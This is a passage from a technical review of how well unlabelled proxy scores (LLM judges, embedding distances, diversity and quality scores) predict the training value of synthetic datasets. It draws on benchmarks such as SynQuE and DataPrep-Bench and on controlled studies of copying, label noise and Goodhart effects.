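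Other methods measure consistency instead of asking a model for a verdict. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which rewards answers that help to predict what other models will say. Its scores rose with accuracy across three Llama models of different sizes, even though the scoring model was much smaller than the largest of them. In *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025), the ratio of consistent to inconsistent answers correlated with accuracy at 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4o mini. Each correlation covers a single model, so these results are weaker evidence that the ratio can be used to choose between models.

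Accuracies are much harder to rank when they differ only slightly. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict which answers a classifier would get wrong, then used the predictions to rank its accuracy on different kinds of text. For tweets from 15 cities, the best language model, Gemma-3-12B, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the true ranking. For 15 categories of Amazon reviews, its average correlation was −0.02, and only one of the four language models had a positive average. The classifiers' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across the cities but only 1.5 across the review categories. When Rammouz and colleagues artificially widened the differences, the correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. The accuracies from the five RingSQL datasets had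 a standard deviation of about 2 points, so they would probably be hard to rank in this way.

Judges may also be least reliable when comparing the best candidates. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) ranks 32 models by the scores judges gave them. The judges tended to agree less about the answers of higher-scoring models, with a correlation of −0.51 between score and agreement.

### Mistakes that models share

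Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 language models gave wrong answers to 160 of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had nine wrong options, but on one question all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. A majority vote would have marked those answers correct with almost complete confidence.

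*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines much larger groups, including 349 models from one public leaderboard. Pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and finds that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

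If one company's language model wrote a synthetic dataset, the team should avoid using a judge from that company. A panel of judges from several companies is safer, but they can still share an assumption. For example, if every judge counts anyone with an open account as an "active customer", they will all score the one candidate that has learned the staff's 90-day rule lower.

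## How closely the scores have tracked real results across tasks

Many tests of proxy scores use only one kind of data, or rank trained models rather than datasets. Two benchmarks compare several dataset scores on the same candidate datasets across a range of tasks. Chen and Zhong's SynQuE ranks synthetic datasets for four tasks using a few unlabelled real inputs. Liang and colleagues' DataPrep-Bench ranks public fine-tuning datasets in six fields. Both teams trained a model on every candidate to compare the scores with real-task performance.

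### The four SynQuE tasks

| Task | Candidates | Real inputs used for scoring | Model trained on each candidate | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 32 | 200 | XGBoost (decision trees) | F1 score |
| Text-to-SQL, three databases | 8 per database | 30 | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Queries with the right result |
| Images, three sets of five classes | 6 per set | 100 | ResNet-50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
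| Web navigation, 13 websites | 5 per website | 20 | Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks completed |

For sentiment, four language models each wrote financial headlines from eight kinds of prompt. Some prompts only explained the labels, while others added writing guidelines, stock tickers or examples. For text-to-SQL, two language models, each given four kinds of prompt, produced eight datasets of 1,000 questions and queries for each database. Two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion made the images, each from three kinds of prompt.

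These three tasks resemble the company's choice between five text-to-SQL datasets, because the candidates are all meant for the same task and differ in how they were made. For web navigation, Chen and Zhong instead randomly divided one collection of synthetic browsing records for each website into five parts. The five candidates for a website therefore differ only by chance, and even a perfect score might show little difference between them.

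The measure for images is mean reciprocal rank. A model scores 1 if it ranks the correct class first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The results below are multiplied by 100, so a model that ranked five classes at random would average about 46.

### How well the rankings matched

The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with real-task performance. The text-to-SQL column is an average over the three databases, and the image column is an average over the three sets of classes. The LENS results include its normalisation steps, and the number after "LENS" is the size of the rating model.

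| Score | Sentiment | Text-to-SQL | Images | Web navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDM (diversity) | 0.68 | 0.48 | −0.30 | −0.11 |
| MAUVE | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.09 |
| PAD (domain classifier) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| MMD (embedding distance) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| LENS, 32B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| LENS, 7B | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.09 | 0.15 |

MDM has both the highest and the lowest correlation in the table. More varied datasets clearly tended to be better on sentiment but tended to be worse on images, where the correlations were −0.37, −0.03 and −0.54 for the three sets of classes. A team that had seen only the sentiment results would have had good reason to trust MDM, and would then have picked poor image datasets.

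The text-to-SQL results are the most consistent. All six scores correlated positively with real results on all three databases, though the strength varied. MAUVE's correlation was 0.74 for the app-store database and 0.24 for the one about computer-science students.

For text-to-SQL, Pearson correlations were often much higher than Spearman correlations. On the student database, MMD had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.33, and MAUVE had 0.78 and 0.24. This could happen if one or two of the eight datasets were far worse than the rest. A score that separated those from the others would have a fairly high Pearson correlation even if it ranked the others in nearly random order. A team could use such a score to avoid the worst datasets, but not to find the best one.

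The image results vary most. For the first set of classes, the correlation was 0.66 for MMD and −0.68 for LENS with the 32B rater and no normalisation. Chen and Zhong attribute this to ambiguous images in the set, such as synthetic stages that look like thrones, but they list "stage" and "throne" in the second set. Another possible reason is that the models learned little, since the average candidate scored 56.9, not far above the 46 expected from guessing. Each test set also had only 150 images, so some of the differences between candidates may be noise.

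On web navigation, no score had a correlation above 0.15. Chen and Zhong attribute the failure of the embedding scores to the length and complexity of the browsing records. They may be right, but the experiment can't confirm this because the candidate datasets were random parts of the same data. A fairer test would use datasets from different generators, as the other three tasks do.

### What the selections gained

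Chen and Zhong report the average performance of each score's top three candidates.

| Selection | Sentiment | Text-to-SQL | Images | Web navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 49.6 | 37.8 | 56.9 | 25.8 |
| Top three by MDM | 54.2 | 43.0 | 54.7 | 25.8 |
| Top three by MAUVE | 54.6 | 43.8 | 56.9 | 26.3 |
| Top three by PAD | 55.3 | 42.0 | 56.5 | 25.7 |
| Top three by MMD | 54.7 | 42.9 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
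| Top three by LENS, 32B | 52.0 | 42.0 | 57.6 | 26.3 |
| Top three by LENS, 7B | 50.5 | 40.8 | 57.2 | 26.5 |

The paper's abstract gives a rise in text-to-SQL accuracy from 30.4% to 38.4% "on average", but these figures are for the app-store database alone, using MMD or MAUVE. That database has 60 real questions, so the gain is about five more correct answers per model. Across all three databases, MAUVE was the best score, raising accuracy from 37.8% to 43.8%.

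The gains also differed between databases. MDM gained 9.6 points on the movie database, the largest gain, while no score gained more than 2.5 points on the student database. But all six scores beat the average candidate on all three databases, which is the strongest result in the benchmark for a team in the company's position.

A team without labels can't know which score will do best, so the average gain across scores is a more realistic guide than the largest gain. A team that picked one of the six scores at random would have gained an average of 4.6 points on text-to-SQL, 4.0 on sentiment, 0.4 on web navigation and nothing on images.

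A higher correlation did not always mean a larger gain. On sentiment, MDM ordered the 32 datasets best, but PAD's top three were 1.1 points better than MDM's. The correlation depends on the order of the whole list, while the gain depends only on the datasets at the top.

The averages for images don't show how much the candidates differed on the third set of classes, where the choice of score mattered a great deal. MMD's top three averaged 64.1, compared with 57.7 for all six candidates, so its bottom three must have averaged 51.3. MDM's top three averaged 52.2, only slightly better than MMD's bottom three.

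On web navigation, the largest gain was from 25.8% to 26.5%, or about four of the 557 tasks. Picking three candidates out of five also limits how much any score can gain. MMD gained as much as the better version of LENS despite a correlation of −0.02, so the gain may well be luck.

These comparisons all use the average candidate as the baseline, so they don't show whether a selected dataset improved on the model before training.

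### Does LENS work on every task?

In Chen and Zhong's tables, normalised LENS with the 32B rater has Spearman and Pearson correlations of −0.28 on the first set of image classes. Its top three candidates there scored 56.4, compared with 57.2 for all six. These results contradict the paper's claim that this is the only score with a positive correlation and a selection gain on every task and split.

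Counting each database and each set of image classes separately gives eight tests. The 32B LENS had a selection gain in seven of them, as did the 7B LENS, MMD and MAUVE, so the 32B version also doesn't stand out if one failure is acceptable. MMD was the only one of the six scores with a positive Pearson correlation in all eight tests, though its correlation on web navigation was only 0.06.

The main evidence for LENS is therefore from web navigation, where its correlation of 0.15 was the highest but still close to zero. LENS can also take much longer than the 15 seconds per dataset cited earlier. In a timing test on a different GPU, the 32B version took about 271 seconds per sentiment dataset, compared with 6 seconds for MMD, including the time to compute embeddings.

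### Perplexity, mixtures and merged datasets

*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Chen and Zhong used Qwen2.5-7B to calculate it for the questions in each text-to-SQL candidate. Its Spearman correlation with accuracy was −0.31 for the student database, −0.25 for the app-store database and 0.24 for the movie database, with an average of −0.11. Reversing the ranking would make the correlation positive for the first two databases but negative for the movie database.

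The paper concludes from this result that methods that predict the best data mixture from small training runs would not work here either. That doesn't follow from the experiment, because those methods train many small models on different mixtures (512 in one study) and learn from the measured results, whereas the perplexity test trained no models for scoring. A simpler reason to rule out those methods is that they need labelled data to measure the results.

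The best combinations of scores tracked real results more closely than single scores did, but only slightly on the task with more candidates. Chen and Zhong tried 7,776 sets of weights for five scores. On sentiment, with 32 candidates, the best mixture had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for MDM alone. For the movie database, the best mixture reached 0.89, compared with 0.65 for the best single score, but that database has only eight candidates, and among thousands of mixtures a few are likely to match the order of eight datasets by luck. The best weights also differed between the two tasks, so a team couldn't simply copy them.

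Another experiment merged the sentiment datasets into larger ones. The table shows how the Spearman correlations changed. If no original dataset went into more than one merged dataset, there were 16 candidates after merging in pairs, eight after merging in fours and four after merging in eights.

| Datasets merged into each candidate | MDM | MMD | PAD | MAUVE | LENS, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
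| 1 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.32 | 0.30 |
| 8 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The task, the real tweets and the synthetic headlines didn't change, yet MDM went from being the best score to ranking the candidates in nearly the reverse of their true order. Chen and Zhong interpret the results as a sign that LENS works better with larger datasets. Size alone can't explain why the correlations for three of the embedding scores became positive again after merging in eights. Merging also makes candidates more alike and leaves fewer of them, so the correlations become less stable. A correlation of 0.68 for one set of candidates doesn't guarantee even a positive one for another set built from the same material.

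In a final experiment, Chen and Zhong used the scores to choose individual headlines. They pooled all 29,235 distinct headlines and took the 333 with the best scores in each sentiment class. Training on PAD's selection gave an F1 score of 55.9, compared with 54.8 for LENS with the 7B rater, 53.2 for MMD and 52.7 for MAUVE. All four beat the average dataset, which scored 49.6. PAD and LENS did better this way than when they chose whole datasets, but MMD and MAUVE did worse. Some of the improvement over 49.6 may come from mixing headlines from many generators. A random selection from the pool would also mix them, but Chen and Zhong did not test one of the same size.

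### Eighteen scores in six fields

The candidates in DataPrep-Bench are mostly well-known public datasets for teaching language models to follow instructions or solve problems. There are 14 for general text, 10 for mathematics, 9 for science, and 8 each for medicine, finance and law. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on them and tested the fine-tuned models on public benchmarks for each field, such as competition problems for mathematics and clinical cases for medicine. They calculated the Pearson correlation between each of 18 scores and the fine-tuned models' performance.

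One of the 18 scores is DAS, the paper's own score, which is based on MMD and uses a public stand-in dataset for each field. Most of the other 17 rate individual examples and average the ratings. QuRating-Expertise estimates how much expertise a text requires, Deita-Quality rates the quality of an answer, and a reward model predicts which answers people would prefer. Superfiltering is based on the difference in loss between a weaker and a stronger language model. Others measure diversity, such as the Vendi score and MTLD, which is based on vocabulary.

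The table shows the size of the average correlation over the three base models, ignoring whether it is positive or negative.

| Score | General text | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| QuRating-Expertise | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Reward model | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
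| Deita-Quality | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Superfiltering | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Perplexity | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| MTLD | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Vendi (BERT encoder) | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

None of the ten scores left out of the table had an average above 0.65 in any field. DAS had the strongest correlation in general text, mathematics and medicine, and tied with QuRating-Expertise in science. Its correlations in these four fields were positive, so datasets closer to the stand-in tended to produce better models. Liang and colleagues regard a score as reliable only when its correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. DAS meets that standard in 11 of the 18 combinations of field and base model, but in none of the combinations for finance or law.

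The medical, finance and law pools each had one dataset from the field and seven from outside it. DAS still had an average correlation of 0.77 in medicine, so the makeup of the pools can't fully explain its weak results in finance and law. Liang and colleagues say that no score had a strong average correlation in either finance or law. That seems inconsistent with Superfiltering's 0.67 in finance, which is nearly as high as DAS's 0.68 in general text.

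### Scores that change direction

A score with a strong negative correlation can be as informative as one with a strong positive correlation, if a team knows which to expect. If a team relies on the quality and diversity scores whose correlation changes sign between fields or base models, it could choose the worst dataset.

The averages reveal some of these changes. In law, Deita-Quality's correlations for the three base models had sizes of 0.46, 0.59 and 0.24. If they all had the same sign, their average would have a size of 0.43. It is only 0.04, so the correlation of 0.59, for Llama, must have had the opposite sign to the other two. The same check shows that the correlations for at least nine of the 17 rival scores changed sign between base models in law, even though the datasets and their scores stayed the same.

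DAS's finance correlations also changed sign between models. Their sizes were 0.18 for Qwen, 0.57 for Llama and 0.14 for Mistral. If all three had the same sign, their average would have a size of 0.30. The actual size is 0.18, so the correlation for Qwen must have had the opposite sign to the other two.

### What the mixture of subjects does to the results

Liang and colleagues deliberately included datasets from outside each field because, they argue, performance would vary too little across relevant datasets alone to give stable correlations. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it makes the task easier than the one many developers face.

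Suppose training on three mathematics datasets gives accuracies of 40%, 44% and 48%, while training on seven datasets on other subjects gives 20%, 21% and so on up to 26%. A score that assigns 1 to every mathematics dataset and 0 to the others has a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with accuracy. But it can't rank the three mathematics datasets, which are the only ones that a developer training a mathematics model would consider.

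The real mathematics pool also had three datasets from the field and seven from outside it. DAS's correlation of 0.86 there may mean that it ranks the three mathematics datasets well, or mostly that it separates mathematics from other subjects. Liang and colleagues don't report separate correlations for the datasets within a field. No such correlation is possible for medicine, where UltraMedical was the only medical candidate, and much of the overall correlation there may depend on how well that one dataset did.

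### When synthetic data lowered performance

The other half of DataPrep-Bench tests ways of making training data. Liang and colleagues had 12 systems turn the same source material, mostly textbooks, into questions and answers for each of the six fields. The systems included fixed processing pipelines, language models prompted directly, and agents that worked through the books in steps. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on each synthetic dataset together with Dolly-15k, a general collection of instructions and answers, and compared the results with those from training on Dolly-15k alone.

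Adding the synthetic data lowered a field's average performance in 84 of the 144 comparisons, raised it in 58 and left it unchanged in two. The next table shows how many of the 12 datasets lowered performance in each field.

| Field | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 5 | 12 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 12 |
| Science | 12 | 12 |
| Medicine | 9 | 0 |
| Finance | 10 | 0 |
| Law | 5 | 0 |

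Every synthetic dataset made Llama worse at general text, mathematics and science, and better at medicine, finance and law. Among the larger changes, its score on general text fell from 67.1% to between 47.4% and 52.9%, and the best finance dataset raised its finance score from 15.1% to 36.5%.

The same dataset could also help one base model and hurt another. Finance data written by an agent running GPT-5.2 lowered Qwen's score by 14.6 points and raised Llama's by 14.4. Qwen already scored 57.8% in finance with Dolly-15k alone, so it may have had less to learn from the textbooks and more to lose. These opposite effects might explain why DAS's finance correlation had opposite signs for the two models. If finance data help Llama but hurt Qwen, closeness to finance data should predict better results for Llama and worse results for Qwen.

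More data didn't reliably help. An agent running GPT-5.3-codex produced 249 finance examples, which raised Qwen's score from 57.8% to 59.3%. A different agent, following detailed instructions that Liang and colleagues designed for the task, produced 106,401, and Qwen's score fell to 55.5%.

Liang and colleagues attribute the losses entirely to the synthetic data, because all the models also trained on Dolly-15k. But adding data also increased the number of training steps and reduced Dolly-15k's share of the training. A control with the same amount of extra general data would show how much of the damage came from the content of the synthetic examples.

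They also argue that ordinary quality scores would have missed these failures. That is plausible, but they report no correlations for the 72 synthetic datasets. DAS is also untested on these datasets, although they are more like the options the company's team must choose between than the public datasets are. For Llama in science, the best choice was to add none of the 12 datasets, but even a perfect ranking of them would only have identified the least harmful one.

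### Why the benchmarks differ

Both benchmarks give some support to embedding distance. In SynQuE, MMD correlated positively with real results for sentiment and text-to-SQL. In DataPrep-Bench, the strongest score overall was DAS, which is also based on MMD. MMD's Pearson correlations were 0.67 for sentiment and 0.70 for text-to-SQL, about the same as DAS's 0.68 in general text and 0.72 in science, though DAS's highest was 0.86. MMD's Spearman correlations on the same two tasks were 0.45 and 0.41, but these can't be compared directly with the DAS figures, which are Pearson correlations.

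The results for diversity scores vary more. MDM was the best score for sentiment and the second best for text-to-SQL, but in DataPrep-Bench neither version of the Vendi score matched DAS in the four fields where DAS did well. The choice of candidates may explain this. If every dataset contains financial headlines, a varied one probably covers more of the real headlines than a repetitive one does. But a varied collection of general conversations may contain little mathematics, so diversity would matter less than subject when the candidates cover different subjects. The two benchmarks also use different diversity scores, so comparing them doesn't test this explanation directly.

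Perplexity's correlation with real results changed sign between databases in SynQuE, but in DataPrep-Bench it had the same sign for all three base models within each field, with average sizes from 0.31 to 0.63. Perplexity may reflect differences between subjects, or between short chat and long technical answers, that don't exist among questions about a single database.

Several other differences could have affected the distance scores. Chen and Zhong compared each candidate with 20 to 200 real inputs, while Liang and colleagues used 5,000 items from a stand-in dataset. DAS can use the stand-in's answers as well as its questions, but a score based on unlabelled real inputs has no answers to use, so it might miss a difference in their style or length. The encoders, kernels and trained models also differed. Neither benchmark varies these factors one at a time across all its tasks, so their separate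 effects are unknown.

Liang and colleagues don't report selection gains, so their results don't show how much performance a developer would gain by choosing the candidate with the highest DAS. Chen and Zhong report them only for the top three candidates together.

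## Why data that resemble the real thing can still teach badly

Correlations like those in SynQuE and DataPrep-Bench don't explain why a dataset that looks close to the real inputs can be a poor training set. Controlled experiments are more informative because researchers change a single, known property of a dataset. In several, the change made the dataset worse for training but left its similarity scores the same or even improved them.

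### Quality and Utility

To measure how useful generated data are, Simionescu and Costa train a classifier on different combinations of real and generated data and test it on other real data with known labels. Their method, called GUIDE, uses four scores:

- a_r, after training on real data;
- a_g, after training only on generated data;
- a_rr, after training on the original real data plus a second batch of real data;
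- a_rg, after training on the original real data plus the same amount of generated data.

They then define

Quality = a_g / a_r,

Utility = (a_rg − a_r) / (a_rr − a_r),

and limit both to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the classifier scores 0.80 with real data and 0.76 with generated data alone, so Quality is 0.95. If more real data would raise the score to 0.84 but generated data raise it only to 0.81, Utility is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. A Utility of 0 can mean that the generated data did nothing or that they did harm.

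Both measures need labelled real data, so neither is a proxy score. The company's team has no labelled staff questions to train on, so Quality is closer to what it wants to know. Utility matters more to a team that already has some real training data and wants to add to it.

Data can have high Quality and low Utility. Simionescu and Costa compared two simple generators on a task with two interlocking spirals of points. The first created points on the line between two existing points of the same class. The second took the difference between two neighbouring points and added it to a third, so it could also create points beyond the existing ones. Both had a Quality of 1.00, but Utility was 0.41 for the first and 0.73 for the second.

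### Copied examples and wrong labels

In controlled tests, Simionescu and Costa started with generated data drawn from the same distribution as the real data, then gradually replaced them with exact copies of real training examples. As the share of copies rose, Utility fell steadily because the classifier already had those examples. But local similarity, which measures how well real and generated items of the same class mix among their nearest neighbours, rose steadily, and MMD also improved. Adding a little noise to the copies gave almost the same result.

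Quality also tended to fall, but less consistently. This makes sense because a copy of a correctly labelled real example is still a good example for a model that hasn't seen the original.

As copying increased, the domain classifier's score showed the generated and real data becoming easier to tell apart in one analysis, but harder in another with different settings. Copies can lower such a classifier's accuracy. If a real item is in the test set and its copy is in the training set with the label "generated", a classifier that memorises its training data will get the real item wrong. Its accuracy can then fall below 50%, which GUIDE's score counts as a difference between the datasets. PAD would instead become negative, making the datasets look closer than two samples from the same source.

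The company could have this problem if it showed a generator the staff's questions as examples. A dataset full of near-copies of those questions would closely resemble the reference sample but might teach the model little about other questions. The team could withhold some staff questions from the generator and use only those for scoring.

Wrong labels are harder to detect. In another test, Simionescu and Costa flipped a growing share of the generated data's labels and left the inputs unchanged. Quality and Utility fell, but the domain classifier's score and all other scores that used only inputs stayed the same. In a separate set of tests with other settings, the domain classifier's score had no consistent relationship with the share of flipped labels. Local similarity fell, because it compares items within each class and the flipped items were in the wrong class. But calculating it requires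 labels for the real data as well.

Even without real labels, the company's team could catch some wrong queries in a synthetic text-to-SQL dataset, for instance by checking a sample by hand.

Accuracy on held-out synthetic data isn't a safe check either. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work? (2026)* describes a classifier trained on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. It performed poorly on real images, but testing it only on synthetic images would not reveal this. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for getting real images wrong, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is likely. The paper also reports that errors on real and synthetic images were correlated, which it says the data alone can't explain.

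### Close generators that add nothing

Real generators can also have a small Fréchet distance and little value for training. Simionescu and Costa trained nine image generators on CIFAR-10, and the table shows the six with the smallest distances. Recall is the share of real images that have a generated image nearby, so it measures how much of the variety in the real images a generator covers.

| Generator | Fréchet distance | Recall | Quality | Utility |
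|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 6.67 | 0.122 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| UNet-CFG | 9.62 | 0.093 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| StyleGAN2-lite | 19.26 | 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Transformer2D | 20.13 | 0.065 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| DCGAN | 21.62 | 0.078 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| WGAN-GP | 42.62 | 0.017 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

StyleGAN2-lite ranked third by distance but added no measured benefit, while Transformer2D ranked fourth and was the most useful of the nine. The difference in recall may explain this, since StyleGAN2-lite covered almost none of the variety in the real data. But recall can't be the whole explanation, because DCGAN had higher recall than Transformer2D and a much lower Quality.

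This example is weaker evidence against Fréchet distance than it seems, because the two generators had almost the same distance, and a developer who chose the generator with the smallest distance would have picked DDPM, which was nearly as useful as the best. Across all nine generators, those with smaller distances tended to have higher Quality, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.58. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, however, StyleGAN2-lite ranked eighth by distance but had the highest Utility, 0.09.

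Other image studies found that synthetic data closer to real data tended to be more useful. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains (2026)* compares each synthetic dataset's MMD from real images with the improvement in a classifier's recall (the share of positive cases it finds). Methods that altered real images stayed closer to the real data and gave larger gains than generators such as StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion. The two groups of methods also differ in other ways, so distance may not explain the larger gains. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data (2026)*, generators whose images were easier to tell from real ones tended to help less on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST.

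Realistic images aren't necessarily useful training data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful (2026)* suggests that text-to-image models make poor training data partly because they gain realism in single images by giving up variety. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure? (2026)* describes cases in which changing a generator's settings makes individual images better but increases their Fréchet distance from real images. In those cases, judging images one at a time and comparing Fréchet distances would lead to different choices of settings, and neither method measures what a model would learn from the images.

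### Variation that doesn't matter for the task

Similarity scores can also respond to differences that don't affect the answer, such as the tags that Elsahar and Gallé added to reviews. One response is to include information about the task in the score.

*Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* proposes a score of this kind for tasks with two classes and too few positive examples. The synthetic positives are altered versions of real negatives, such as healthy chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia added. The calculation has three steps.

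1. Train a linear classifier on the embeddings of real positives and real negatives. Its weight vector, w, gives the direction in which the two classes differ.
2. Subtract each original image's embedding from that of its altered version. These differences show how the alteration moves images.
3. Find the combination of differences that comes closest to w, and call it w_proj.

The score, Discriminative Span, is

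DS = 1 − ‖w − w_proj‖ / ‖w‖.

It equals 1 if the differences can reproduce w exactly, and 0 if they are all at right angles to it.

Suppose embeddings have three coordinates and w = (4, 3, 0), so the third coordinate doesn't affect the classifier. If the alteration changes only the first coordinate, the closest match to w is (4, 0, 0). The error has length 3 and w has length 5, so DS = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If different images change by different amounts in the first two coordinates, combining those changes can reproduce w, and DS is then 1. If the alteration changes only the third coordinate, DS is 0, however large the change.

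With enough images, even random differences can reproduce any w. The pneumonia dataset had 1,036 image pairs, and two of the encoders produced embeddings of only 512 numbers, so a plain least-squares fit gave a score of almost 1. The method therefore keeps only the main directions of change and penalises large coefficients.

The researchers tested the score on five image datasets: horses turned into zebras, apples into oranges, healthy X-rays into pneumonia cases, healthy skin into skin with lesions, and cat photographs with a watermark added. For each dataset, they trained three neural networks on real negatives and synthetic positives and took the best F1 score. The table shows the Pearson correlation between several measures and that F1 score, using three encoders.

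| Measure | CLIP | DINOv2 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.52 | 0.11 | −0.96 |
| Number of directions in the differences | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.31 |
| Discriminative Span | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If closer data are better, Fréchet distance should correlate negatively with performance. The correlation was strongly negative with ResNet-18 but positive with CLIP and DINOv2. The pneumonia images had the worst F1 score, 0.64. Of the five datasets, they were the closest to real positives when measured with CLIP and the furthest when measured with ResNet-18. The variety of the alterations, measured by the number of directions, predicted almost nothing with CLIP and DINOv2.

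The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the embeddings of real negatives and synthetic positives, then tested on real examples of both classes. It had the highest correlation whichever encoder produced the embeddings, which isn't surprising, because it is a small version of the experiment whose result it predicts.

Both of these task-based measures require labelled real examples, so the company's team couldn't calculate either. Discriminative Span uses them to find w, and the probe uses them for its test. A text-to-SQL model also has no single direction that separates right from wrong answers.

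Five datasets are too few to support strong conclusions, and the pneumonia dataset strongly influences the results. The other four F1 scores were all between 0.88 and 0.99. Without pneumonia, Discriminative Span's correlations become 0.04 with CLIP, 0.87 with DINOv2 and −0.27 with ResNet-18, while the probe's all stay at 0.87 or higher. So the evidence is stronger for the probe than for Discriminative Span.

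Each task also had only one synthetic dataset, so the experiment compares tasks, whereas a team needs to compare datasets for the same task. An appendix describes test sets made of real negatives and synthetic positives. If that description is right, the F1 scores wouldn't measure performance on the real task.

### Generating data to improve the score

The candidates discussed so far existed before anyone calculated a score. If a developer generates or selects data to improve the score, the score may predict real-task performance less well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

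*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment (2024)* analyses a simple model of the problem,

M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. If G and ξ are independent, follow bell curves centred on zero and vary equally, the expected value of G is half of M. Choosing a higher score still helps on average, but only half as much as the score suggests. If very large errors are more common than very large values of G, the highest scores come mostly from errors. Among those top scores, a higher M can even go with a lower G.

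Suppose the company's team has a program that makes thousands of candidate datasets and keeps the one with the smallest MMD from the 30 staff questions. If a faulty run outputs just those 30 questions with the wrong queries attached, the MMD is zero and the program will keep that dataset. The more candidates the program makes, the more likely it is to produce such a dataset.

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports similar failures with images. The researchers gave some generated images more weight than others, choosing the weights to reduce Fréchet distance. The distance fell sharply, but the images were no better. A related kernel distance also fell, though the researchers hadn't tried to reduce it. The drop was much smaller with encoders that hadn't learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

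Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, designed a noise pattern to add to every image from a generator. The noise was clearly visible, but it reduced the Fréchet distance from 3.31 to 2.56. They also trained a generator to reduce the distance directly. Late in training, the distance fell by 29.4% when measured with the encoder used for training, but rose by 8.5% when measured with another encoder. A team that optimises one score should therefore check the result with an encoder not used in the optimisation.

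Optimising a distance can still be worthwhile. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation (2026)* reports that training generators this way consistently improved their images. In one case, the training enabled a generator designed to work in many steps to produce good images in one step, cutting the distance from about 300 to 0.72.

Neither study tests whether the images are better for training, but *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* does. The researchers tuned generators in this way, trained models on the synthetic scans to outline tumours, and tested those models on real liver scans. The table shows the Dice score, which measures how well the predicted and true tumour areas overlap, for two collections of scans.

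| Encoder used to tune the generator | LiTS | MCT |
|---|---|---|
| None (generator not tuned) | 46.9 | 60.9 |
| InceptionV3 (ordinary photographs) | 44.5 | 55.8 |
| RadInceptionV3 (medical scans) | 47.2 | 52.4 |
| BiomedCLIP (biomedical images and text) | 47.7 | 62.9 |
| MedDINOv3 (abdominal CT scans) | 52.3 | 64.5 |

Reducing the same distance helped with some encoders and hurt with others. RadInceptionV3, which was trained on medical images, gave the worst result on MCT, so an encoder with that training wasn't always a safe choice. The researchers could identify the best encoder because they had real scans with labelled tumours.

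### Filtering towards a reference set

Developers of language models often filter web text with a domain classifier. They train it to distinguish a trusted reference set from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that look most like the reference. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) tested how strict such a filter should be. The reference set was OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, and the filters discarded between 41% and 93% of the text. Gao took 40 GB of text from each filter so that every model had the same amount of training data.

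As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks first rose, then fell. Gao suggests that strict filters favour pages that superficially resemble the reference set over pages that are good.

A second test supports part of this explanation. Gao measured how much of the filtered text resembled books or medical abstracts, which are good sources of text but differ from OpenWebText2. The share of book-like text stayed about the same until the filter had discarded roughly 60% of the pages, then dropped sharply. Medical text began to disappear earlier. Accuracy on tasks related to each kind of text fell after that kind had become scarce.

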